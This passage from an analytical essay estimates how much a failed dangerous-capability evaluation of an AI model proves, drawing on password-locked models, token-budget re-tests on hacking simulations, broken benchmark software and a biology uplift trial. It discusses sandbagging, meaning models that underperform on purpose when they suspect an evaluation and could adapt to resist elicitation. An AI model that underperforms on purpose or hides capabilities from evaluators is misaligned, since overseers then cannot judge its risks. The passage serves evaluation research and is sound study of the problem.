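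The eleven successes are also weaker evidence than eleven independent ones would be, because the same researchers locked all the models in much the same way. If fine-tuning could undo one lock, it could probably undo the others. If the correlation between results is 0.5, the correction survey statisticians use for correlated samples reduces the eleven models to the equivalent of 1.8 independent ones, and the lower bound on the success rate falls from 76% to about 20%. The 0.5 is a guess, but the calculation shows why testing a new kind of lock would be more informative than testing another model with the same kind.

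An evaluator can draw very different conclusions from a record like this, depending on whether they use it cautiously or as a best estimate. Suppose their prior is 50%, the model still fails after fine-tuning on one demonstration, and there are no false positives. If they use the lower bound of 22% from Cedar and Oak as the sensitivity, the posterior is 44%. If they instead considered every sensitivity from 0 to 100% equally likely before the two successes, the average sensitivity after them is 75%, and the posterior is 20%. Most of the difference comes from the evaluator's initial assumption about sensitivity, because two cases are too few to override it.

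Twenty-nine independent successes in a row would support a lower bound of 90% on an elicitation method's success rate. A failed attempt with that method would then lower the 50% prior to 9% or less. Researchers could build that many locked models, but they would have to vary the locks, the tasks and the models enough for the results to be close to independent.

### Whether deliberate concealment resembles the real thing

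All these figures describe capabilities that researchers hid on purpose. Real hidden capabilities might be harder to recover, in which case the measured sensitivities would be too high.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule about when to perform well, while a real model's performance might depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained the strong version of each model specifically to do the task, which may have made the skill easy to bring out. A capability that a model picked up incidentally might need many more demonstrations. For this reason, they consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about intentional sandbagging.

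Some of their experiments support the concern. Fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, which suggests that almost any further training can weaken these locks. The effect was too small to explain the main results. In a separate experiment with very small models and an artificial task, models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training, but they still needed few demonstrations.

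Sandbagging that a model adopts for its own reasons could differ even more. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to undo than a password lock, because the model might adapt to resist elicitation by performing well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and underperforming elsewhere. They also think it could be easier to detect. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it, while a model that had to decide for itself might reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. The objection is therefore stronger against the recovery figures than against the detection figures.

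Le and colleagues tested a less artificial form of concealment that had no fixed password. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting still recovered between 95% and 101% of the gap in three model families. When they trained a model to conceal its ability in free-form answers instead of multiple-choice ones, grafting failed in three of four usable training runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency.

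They also found direct evidence that success against one kind of concealment may not carry over to another. Grafting recovered 96% to 104% of the gap when the researchers worked out the changes on models with the same kind of concealment, but about 0% when they worked them out on models merely instructed to underperform and applied them to password-locked ones. Grafting may be unusually specific, and fine-tuning could transfer better, but the circuit-broken model shows that fine-tuning has limits too.

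The objection justifies lowering the estimated sensitivity but not discarding the experiments. Suppose an evaluator thinks a hidden capability has a 60% chance of responding to fine-tuning like an ordinary password lock, with a sensitivity of 90%, and a 40% chance of resisting like a circuit-broken one, with a sensitivity of 20%. The average sensitivity is then 62%, so a failure lowers a 50% prior to 28%, compared with 9% if password locks were representative. Any chance that the model could defeat elicitation altogether also sets a minimum for the likelihood ratio.

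A method's failures in these experiments are more likely to generalize than its successes. If a method cannot recover a capability hidden by a simple lock, there is little reason to expect it to work against concealment that is at least as strong. Prompting did poorly in the auditing game, which is a good reason to give little weight to a null result from prompting alone when sandbagging is a serious possibility. This reason is weaker for a cooperative model, whose capabilities prompting might elicit quite well.

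Password-locked models also leave out some common reasons for a null result. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that experiments on these models don't estimate how much a model could gain from better tools or a better scaffold. An evaluation could restore every locked model perfectly and still have low sensitivity because it stopped each run too early or gave the model a broken tool.

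## What re-tests with larger budgets and repaired test software reveal

To measure how much early stopping or a broken tool lowered a model's score, evaluators can fix the problem and test the model again. Both tests must use the same version of the model. If the model now does a task that it failed before, the earlier result was a false negative. Nobody has to hide a capability in the model beforehand to show that the first test missed it.

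### Larger token budgets

The best data of this kind come from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular in which each organisation ran part of its private set of hacking tasks with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models had been released by the end of November 2025. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave the models a compaction tool to help them keep track of more of their earlier work.

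Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, especially for the newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each additional point required a larger budget increase than the last. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

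In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to twelve models and seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models on software, mathematics, medical and general academic tasks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. They also used AISI's existing data on 71 hacking tasks and one large network simulation. Each model attempted each task in five separate runs and could submit many answers in each run. On the tasks outside cybersecurity, they compared runs in which the model learned whether an answer was right with runs in which it did not.

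The researchers recorded how many tokens each successful run had used when it first succeeded, then counted that run as a failure at every smaller budget. One long run can therefore show what an evaluator with any smaller budget would have seen. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way on the smaller budget. A model that knew it had few tokens might hurry and succeed sooner, in which case the method overstates how many successes would be missed on a small budget.

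AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the later work, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes experts 12 hours. Even so, an evaluator who wanted to know whether the best models could reliably do eight-hour hacking tasks would have answered no at the smaller budget and yes at the larger one. The larger budget also made progress look faster, which affects any prior based on trends.

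Tests with small token budgets underestimate a model's ability most on long tasks. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take the human a minute, and millions for one that would take an hour. A token limit therefore works much like a limit on task length, and a serious attack usually takes a long time.

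GPT-5.5's results on AISI's six longest tasks show this on a small scale. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier paper on the simulation, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

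The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished the attack. The best single run completed 22 steps. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Counting only completed attacks would have recorded every run as a failure and missed the progress models were still making when their tokens ran out.

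Mythos Preview's first completions came at the 100-million-token budget. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10. AISI later reported 3 in 10.

No model that AISI tested could take over the network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If all twelve completions in the latest counts (three by the first Mythos checkpoint, six by the newer one and three by GPT-5.5) needed at least that many, an evaluator with a limit of 25 million tokens would have seen 30 failures in 30 attempts. Repeating the short test would probably not have helped much. If more than 22% of completions took fewer than 30 million tokens, there would be less than a 5% chance that all twelve took longer. A failure at 10 million tokens was therefore almost no evidence about whether a model could succeed with 100 million.

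Even the larger budget may have been too small for some models. In AISI's April comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, without finishing. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models in their data, including Opus 4.6, were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low number of steps, and the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high number. More tokens might have taken Opus 4.6 further, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the skill.

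A budget that is adequate for one simulation can also be too small for another. On Zero Energy, the harder network that the two Astra models solved, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. A 50-million-token limit would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded.

### From solved tasks to a sensitivity

A re-test gives an estimate of the first test's sensitivity:

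estimated sensitivity = tasks solved at the low budget / tasks solved at the high budget

If a model solves 45 tasks with a small budget and 60 with a large one, testing with the small budget detected at most 75% of the tasks the model can solve. If there are no false positives, a failure on one of these tasks at the small budget has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.25.

It would be a mistake to read AISI's 8% as the miss rate of a 10-million-token limit. The 8% is a share of all the tasks, including those that no model solved at any budget. A miss rate is a share of the tasks that the models could do, so it depends on how many they solved in total. The table shows what the 8% would mean for four different totals:

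| Solved by 50 million tokens | Solved by 10 million | Sensitivity at 10 million | Chance that a task failed at 10 million is solvable with 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 91% | 44% |
| 60% | 52% | 87% | 17% |
| 30% | 22% | 73% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 8% |

The miss rate is 9% in the top row and 80% in the bottom one. The last column is the posterior for someone who knows only that a task belongs to the set. It equals the 8% divided by the share of tasks still unsolved at 10 million tokens. The top row has the most sensitive test but the least reassuring failures, because the models could do nearly all of the tasks, so the prior was very high.

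The 8% figure is rough. It would be about six tasks in a set of 71, and AISI says it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

The figures that McFadyen and colleagues give for other benchmarks are enough for a rough calculation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, allowing further answers after the first raised the average score by 17.3 points, or by a factor of 1.71. That implies a final score of about 42%. The models gained 11.9 points after passing the usual budget of 64,000 tokens, so they must have been at about 30% when they reached it. The usual budget therefore found about 71% of what the larger one did. The same calculation for three more benchmarks gives:

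| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Points gained | Implied sensitivity of the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 71% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 82% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | over 99% |

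The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The figures for the two software benchmarks are high partly because the re-tests increased the budget only slightly, and any test looks sensitive when compared with a re-test that is hardly better. By contrast, AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

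All these ratios are upper bounds on sensitivity if the claim is about what the model could do with better elicitation, because tests at the larger budget will have missed some capability too. In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, the model would succeed 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens, and the estimated sensitivity at that budget would be 58%. If the gains continued for one more doubling, the success rate at 100 million would be about 35%, and the estimated sensitivity at 10 million would drop to 49%, which a better scaffold could lower further.

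If the capability claim is about an attacker with exactly the larger budget and the same scaffold, the ratio is a direct estimate rather than an upper bound, subject to sampling error. It could also be too low if some of the extra successes came from undetected cheating.

### What one failure is worth at each budget

AISI's illustration also shows that a single failure is stronger evidence when the budget is larger. Suppose the claim is that someone with 50 million tokens per attempt could get the model to do a certain task 30% of the time, and assume that an incapable model never succeeds. If the claim is true, the success rate at 2 million tokens is 5%, so one failure at that budget has a likelihood ratio of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and lowers a 50% prior to 49%. One failure at 50 million tokens has a ratio of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and lowers the same prior to 41%.

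A single failure is not strong evidence at either budget, but the difference between the budgets grows with repetition. Ten independent failures lower the 50% prior to 37% at the small budget and to 3% at the large one. At AISI's average cost, the ten long runs would cost about $100. The expense becomes serious when an evaluator must repeat them for many tasks and models.

The same 50 million tokens could instead cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each of these had an independent 5% chance of success, together they would detect the capability 72% of the time, far more often than the one long attempt. But the 5% might be an average over tasks, with the model always solving one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solving the rest. Repetition would then leave the sensitivity for a randomly chosen task at 5%. The Last Ones is close to this second case, since repeating short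 attempts, however many times, doesn't seem to achieve what a long one can.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of task. Dividing a budget among several attempts helped most on sets of questions and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. An evaluator testing for long attacks should generally use more of the budget to make each attempt longer.

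### When more tokens do not help

On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. According to AISI, extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little where it gets weak feedback or none. Written advice about laboratory work may resemble HealthBench more than it resembles hacking, because a model can't check from its own text whether an experiment would work.

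A plateau is a useful check on a test's sensitivity. If the last doubling of the budget changed almost nothing, the budget limit probably didn't cause the failures. McFadyen and colleagues treat a model as having levelled off when its gain over the last doubling is less than about 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so those tests had not found the models' limits.

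But a plateau is evidence only about the settings the evaluator varied. On HealthBench, longer runs made almost no difference, but allowing several answers raised the share of runs that scored above a set mark by 14 points, with most of the gain in the first three answers. An evaluator who increased the budget but accepted only one answer would have seen a plateau and missed this improvement. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains may result from the test procedure.

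The scoring credited the best answer in a run, and on HealthBench the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who could not tell which answer was best would therefore not get all of those 14 points. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports another negative result. Government bodies in nine jurisdictions jointly tested two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. On the harder set, Cybench, doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought only a negligible improvement. The model had used up the original limit in about 81% of its failures, which had looked like strong evidence that the limit was too low.

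Model E had often been repeating itself. In 55% of the transcripts the researchers checked, its reasoning hardly changed from one step to the next, and in 29% it took an identical action at least three times in a row. Its case shows why evaluators need a re-test to learn whether a limit matters, since a model that runs out of tokens may have been close to a solution or may have had no prospect of one.

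The re-test was modest, however. If each doubling adds the same amount, the twentyfold increase from 2.5 to 50 million tokens would add more than four times as much as a single doubling. Model E also solved only about 10% of Cybench attempts, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. The result is good evidence that the 2.5-million-token limit was not reducing this model's performance much, but poor evidence about newer models, which make better use of extra tokens.

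Model F, by contrast, reached the limit in only 19% of its Cybench failures because it usually used a tool to end the task long before then. A larger budget doesn't help when a model quits early, but an evaluator might learn more by removing the tool or telling the model to continue.

### Faults in the test software

The joint exercise also had failures unrelated to the models' skill. The instructions for one task in Intercode, the easier set, said to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused 4 failures in 10 attempts. Counting such attempts, or runs disqualified for cheating, as failures weakens the evidence.

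On another task, both models failed all ten of their attempts. In the transcript the researchers examined, the model could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. If the task was impossible without that file, a model of any skill would have failed every time, so the twenty failures had a likelihood ratio of 1.

A search for telltale phrases found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. These percentages probably overstate the rate of false negatives, since the tasks could still be solved in other ways and some runs would have failed anyway. Even so, such faults can be common enough to matter.

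A single setting can invalidate a model's score on an entire benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all, by running ten models on them. One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, which is enough for the letters of a multiple-choice answer. But the service used to run GPT-5.4 rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens, so every request failed. The scoring program looked for answers in the error messages and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

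Dividing the two scores gives a sensitivity of 0.4%, which is too high because the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. A model that knew nothing about security would have received the same messages and nearly the same score, so the test could not distinguish GPT-5.4 from such a model. The likelihood ratio of GPT-5.4's failure was therefore 1, and adding thousands more questions would not have changed it.

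The audit found other faults of similar size. RedSage-Bench stopped a model's output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6's reasoning before it gave an answer. Correcting this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the correct answer and 80% when only the beginning had to match.

Faults in test software can also exaggerate a capability. On one task, Gemma-4 gave only two answers in 1,000 that the software could read, and both were right. The software left out the unreadable answers and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong, the obvious correction, would have given 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues obtained 70.9% with a standard set-up that could read the answers.

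These cases are the most extreme from an audit that was looking for faults. The audit found 15 types of fault, with at least two in every benchmark, but many had small effects on most models. The benchmarks also consist largely of questions about security and do not require carrying out an attack. The audit therefore does not show how sensitive dangerous-capability tests typically are, but it does show that a test's sensitivity can be zero even when the test appears to have run normally.

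A positive control can miss such a fault if the fault affects the tested model but not the control. The five-token limit disabled GPT-5.4 but none of the other nine models, and the line-break rule severely impaired only Qwen3.6. An evaluator who had checked SecEval on one of the unaffected models would have concluded that the test worked. The control needs to run through the same service and with the same settings as the tested model. Reading the raw outputs also helps, because error messages and empty answers are easy to recognise.

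A success rate that stays flat as the token budget grows does not rule out broken test software. If a necessary file is missing, the rate stays at zero however many tokens the model has, just as it would if the model lacked the skill. A plateau is therefore reassuring only after something has succeeded at the same task under the same conditions.

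## A null result from a randomized trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

When the danger is that an AI model will help a person cause harm, researchers can run an uplift trial, which tests people using the model rather than the model alone. They give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how often each group succeeds. The participants are the elicitation procedure, because the model's knowledge helps only if they ask for it, recognise a good answer and act on it.

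*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. Benchmarks had suggested that AI help might have a large effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

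### The trial and its results

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

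The primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers chose in advance as the main test, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
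| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions (80% succeeded with AI, 63% without). Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

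### Statistical power as sensitivity

A trial's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference if an effect of a stated size exists. Power is the trial's sensitivity, s, to the claim that AI has an effect of that size. The false-positive rate, f, is the significance level, which was 5% here. A non-significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of (1 − power) / (1 − 0.05).

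Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That would mean AI roughly tripled the odds of success (an odds ratio of about 3). Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. Both groups did much worse than either forecast. Based on the internet-only group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

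| Claim about the core tasks | Power | Likelihood ratio of a non-significant result | A 30% prior falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of about 3, at the success rates planned for | 90% | 0.11 | 4% |
| Odds ratio of 3, at the success rate observed | 73% | 0.28 | 11% |
| Odds ratio of 2, at the success rate observed | 36% | 0.67 | 22% |

The trial had low statistical power because so few people succeeded. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's test. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, the AI group would have been expected to have only about ten. A trial of the same size could have detected a doubling far more often on a task that 20% of people complete unaided.

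### Doubling compared with no effect

The success counts are more informative than the fact that the result was not significant. There were four successes with AI and five without, which favours no effect over a doubling. Nine successes with AI and five without would not have been significant either, but would have favoured a doubling over no effect by 1.8 to 1.

To calculate how strongly, let b be the success rate without AI and r the factor by which AI multiplies it. The probability of the observed counts is proportional to:

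(rb)^4 × (1 − rb)^73 × b^5 × (1 − b)^71

The hypothesis of no effect (r = 1) fits best when b is 5.9%. Doubling (r = 2) fits best when b is 3.9%, which makes the rate with AI 7.8%. At these values of b, the trial's result is 0.39 times as probable under doubling as under no effect (the likelihood ratio). A reader who began with a 30% probability that AI doubles success, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower it to 14%. Someone who shared the forecasters' expectations and began at 70% should still be at 47%.

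The calculation has to treat the baseline rate as uncertain. If the 6.6% in the internet-only group were exactly right, the likelihood ratio would be 0.08 and the 30% prior would fall to 3%. But that group's five successes could easily have come from a baseline of 4%, and four successes in the AI group would then be unsurprising even if AI doubles the rate. An alternative to choosing the best-fitting baseline for each hypothesis is to average over all baselines, with each equally likely beforehand, which gives a ratio of about 0.25 and a posterior of 10%.

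The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.39 to 0.71 and the posterior from 14% to 23%.

### Why the endpoints disagree

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all on such a task at 85.5%.

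This estimate provides almost no evidence for choosing between doubling and no effect. Under a normal approximation on a logarithmic scale, the interval has its midpoint at 1.39 and implies a standard error of 0.32. Factors of 2 and 1 are almost equally far from the midpoint, so the likelihood ratio for doubling against no effect is about 0.90, which lowers a 30% prior for doubling only to 28%. Centring the curve on 1.42 instead gives a ratio of 1.03.

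The approximation treats the researchers' posterior as if it came from the data alone. Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative". A prior for the logarithm of the effect that was centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 1, would put 95% of the probability between a sevenfold reduction and a sevenfold increase. If they used that prior, removing it would raise the ratio from 0.90 to 1.15. A much narrower prior would have pulled the estimate further towards no effect, and removing it could make the data modest evidence for doubling.

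The two endpoints separate other effect sizes from no effect very differently too:

| Factor by which AI multiplies success | Ratio from the core-task counts | 30% prior becomes | Ratio from the per-task estimate | 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.72 | 24% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 14% | 0.90 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 6% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1% | under 0.01 | under 1% |

Both are good evidence against a very large effect. They differ on a small effect because they concern different claims. If success on each of three tasks were independent of the others, multiplying the chance of success on each by 1.42 would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. A factor of 1.26 on each would double it. The chance of success on cell culture alone could not double, because 55% of people succeeded without AI.

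Success on one task was far from independent of success on the others, however. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances for each task, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result. But multiplying the internet-only group's three success rates would predict that about one person completed everything, and five did. Some participants were probably better at all the tasks, and nobody could attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture.

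The primary endpoint therefore depended heavily on whether the same people succeeded at different tasks. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it, but only four of those 14 completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine. The numbers are too small to tell whether AI helped some people produce the virus who then failed at cloning, or whether the difference is due to chance.

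The Bayesian model estimates 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Under the same normal approximation, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.48 for doubling, which lowers the 30% prior to 17%. The ratio is closer to 1 than the one from the raw counts because the model also uses the more favourable results on other tasks. A posterior between 10% and 17% is reasonable for the claim that AI doubles the chance of completing the sequence. The per-task estimate does not justify lowering the probability much for the separate claim that AI doubles success on a typical task.

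### Novices as an elicitation procedure

The participants did not always get good help from the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result.

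Novices can gain a great deal from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is strong evidence that AI helped with those tasks. But AI brought no improvement on a test that required long written answers about virology. An evaluator who used the overall result to predict laboratory success would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found.

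The novices may also have got much less out of the models than the models could provide. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap.

A later reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND gives reason to doubt that the novices' lack of hands-on skill entirely explains the laboratory result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong materials, and in their last attempt 31 of the 60 used the wrong materials or the wrong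 method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

People with a workable plan succeeded 41% of the time. If all 60 had started with one and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people with AI would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models may have caused a substantial share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. This is evidence that bad advice is now a smaller obstacle, but they did not run a new trial with people to measure how much more novices would achieve.

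### Which claims the result bears on

The null result concerns the difference AI made. The trial did show that a novice with AI can complete the core tasks, because four people did. The 95% interval for the success rate among novices with AI runs from 2% to 13%. A developer needs the comparison between groups to judge how much its model adds to the danger, and the success rate itself to judge how many people could do the work.

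Hong and colleagues' result bears most directly on novices with mid-2025 models, four hours of training in using AI, and eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also does not show what novices could do with specialised software built around a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

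Some features of the trial made success easier than in a real attack, which makes the null result more reassuring. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project. The eight-week limit made success harder, as a token budget does when a model is tested alone, so it makes the result less reassuring. The AI group had got further through most of the steps when time ran out. With more time, it might have completed more tasks than the internet-only group, or the internet-only group might have caught up. The trial is therefore weak evidence about an actor who has a year, and how far it limits expectations for newer models depends on how quickly models improve.

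Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The trial's results alone would not necessarily bring forecasts closer together. If everyone multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio, someone whose odds were ten times another person's will still have odds ten times as high. Some of the convergence may have come from seeing other people's forecasts, or from people with higher initial estimates treating the trial as stronger evidence than others did.

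## Setting the prior from scaling trends

How quickly earlier models improved also helps to set the prior for a new one. Earlier models have usually attempted similar tasks, and their results suggest how well the new model should do. A prior based on those results is easier to defend than a round figure such as 50%, because other people can check the data and dispute the assumptions.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR finds this by estimating how long an expert would need for each task and fitting a curve that relates the model's success to that time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An evaluator can therefore plot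 the horizons on a logarithmic scale, extend the trend line to the new model's release date, and use the scatter of earlier models around the line as a first estimate of the forecast error. The prior is the probability, under this forecast, that the new model's horizon exceeds the danger threshold.

Suppose the last model had a horizon of 4 hours, horizons double every four months, and a successor arrives four months later. The central forecast for the successor is 8 hours. If the danger threshold is 16 hours, the successor has to beat the forecast by at least one doubling. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, the prior probability of that is 16%.

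In general, let H be the last horizon, T the threshold, t the time since the last model, D the doubling time and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error in doublings. Then:

prior = 1 − Φ((log₂(T/H) − t/D) / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from the mean. In the example, log₂(16/4) is 2, t/D is 1 and σ is 1, so the prior is 1 − Φ(1), or 16%. If the successor then fails an evaluation with a sensitivity of 80% and no false positives, the posterior is 4%. With a prior of 50%, it would be 17%.

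This prior applies to tasks of a given length in general, not to any particular task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon fell between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert that long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore pass a 16-hour threshold and still be unable to carry out a specific 16-hour attack.

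### When the trend and the test share a bias

When AISI re-tested the best models with larger token budgets, their horizons on hacking tasks grew about sevenfold. If the 4-hour figure came from the smaller budget but the threshold concerns an attacker with the larger one, the last model's horizon with the larger budget was 28 hours, and the forecast for its successor is 56 hours. The successor is then past the threshold unless it falls at least 1.8 doublings short of the forecast, and the same calculation now gives a prior of about 96%.

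Testing the successor at the small budget would not expose the mistake. Even a perfect measurement of the small-budget horizon would detect the capability only in models that reach 16 hours at that budget, which corresponds to 112 hours at the larger one. Only about 16% of capable models would be that strong, so a null result should lower the probability by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who trusted both the trend and the test would instead lower it from 16% to almost zero.

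The null result is no evidence about the sevenfold bias, because it has an 84% chance of occurring whether or not the bias exists. It would still look like confirmation of the forecast, since someone with a 16% prior expects the model to fail. An evaluator who thought there was a 50% chance that the bias existed would have a prior of 56%, and a null result from even this otherwise perfect test would lower it only to 48%.

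Re-running an earlier model at the larger budget would be more useful, because it would measure the bias directly. But one such measurement may not be enough. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, with one recent model's horizon rising from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

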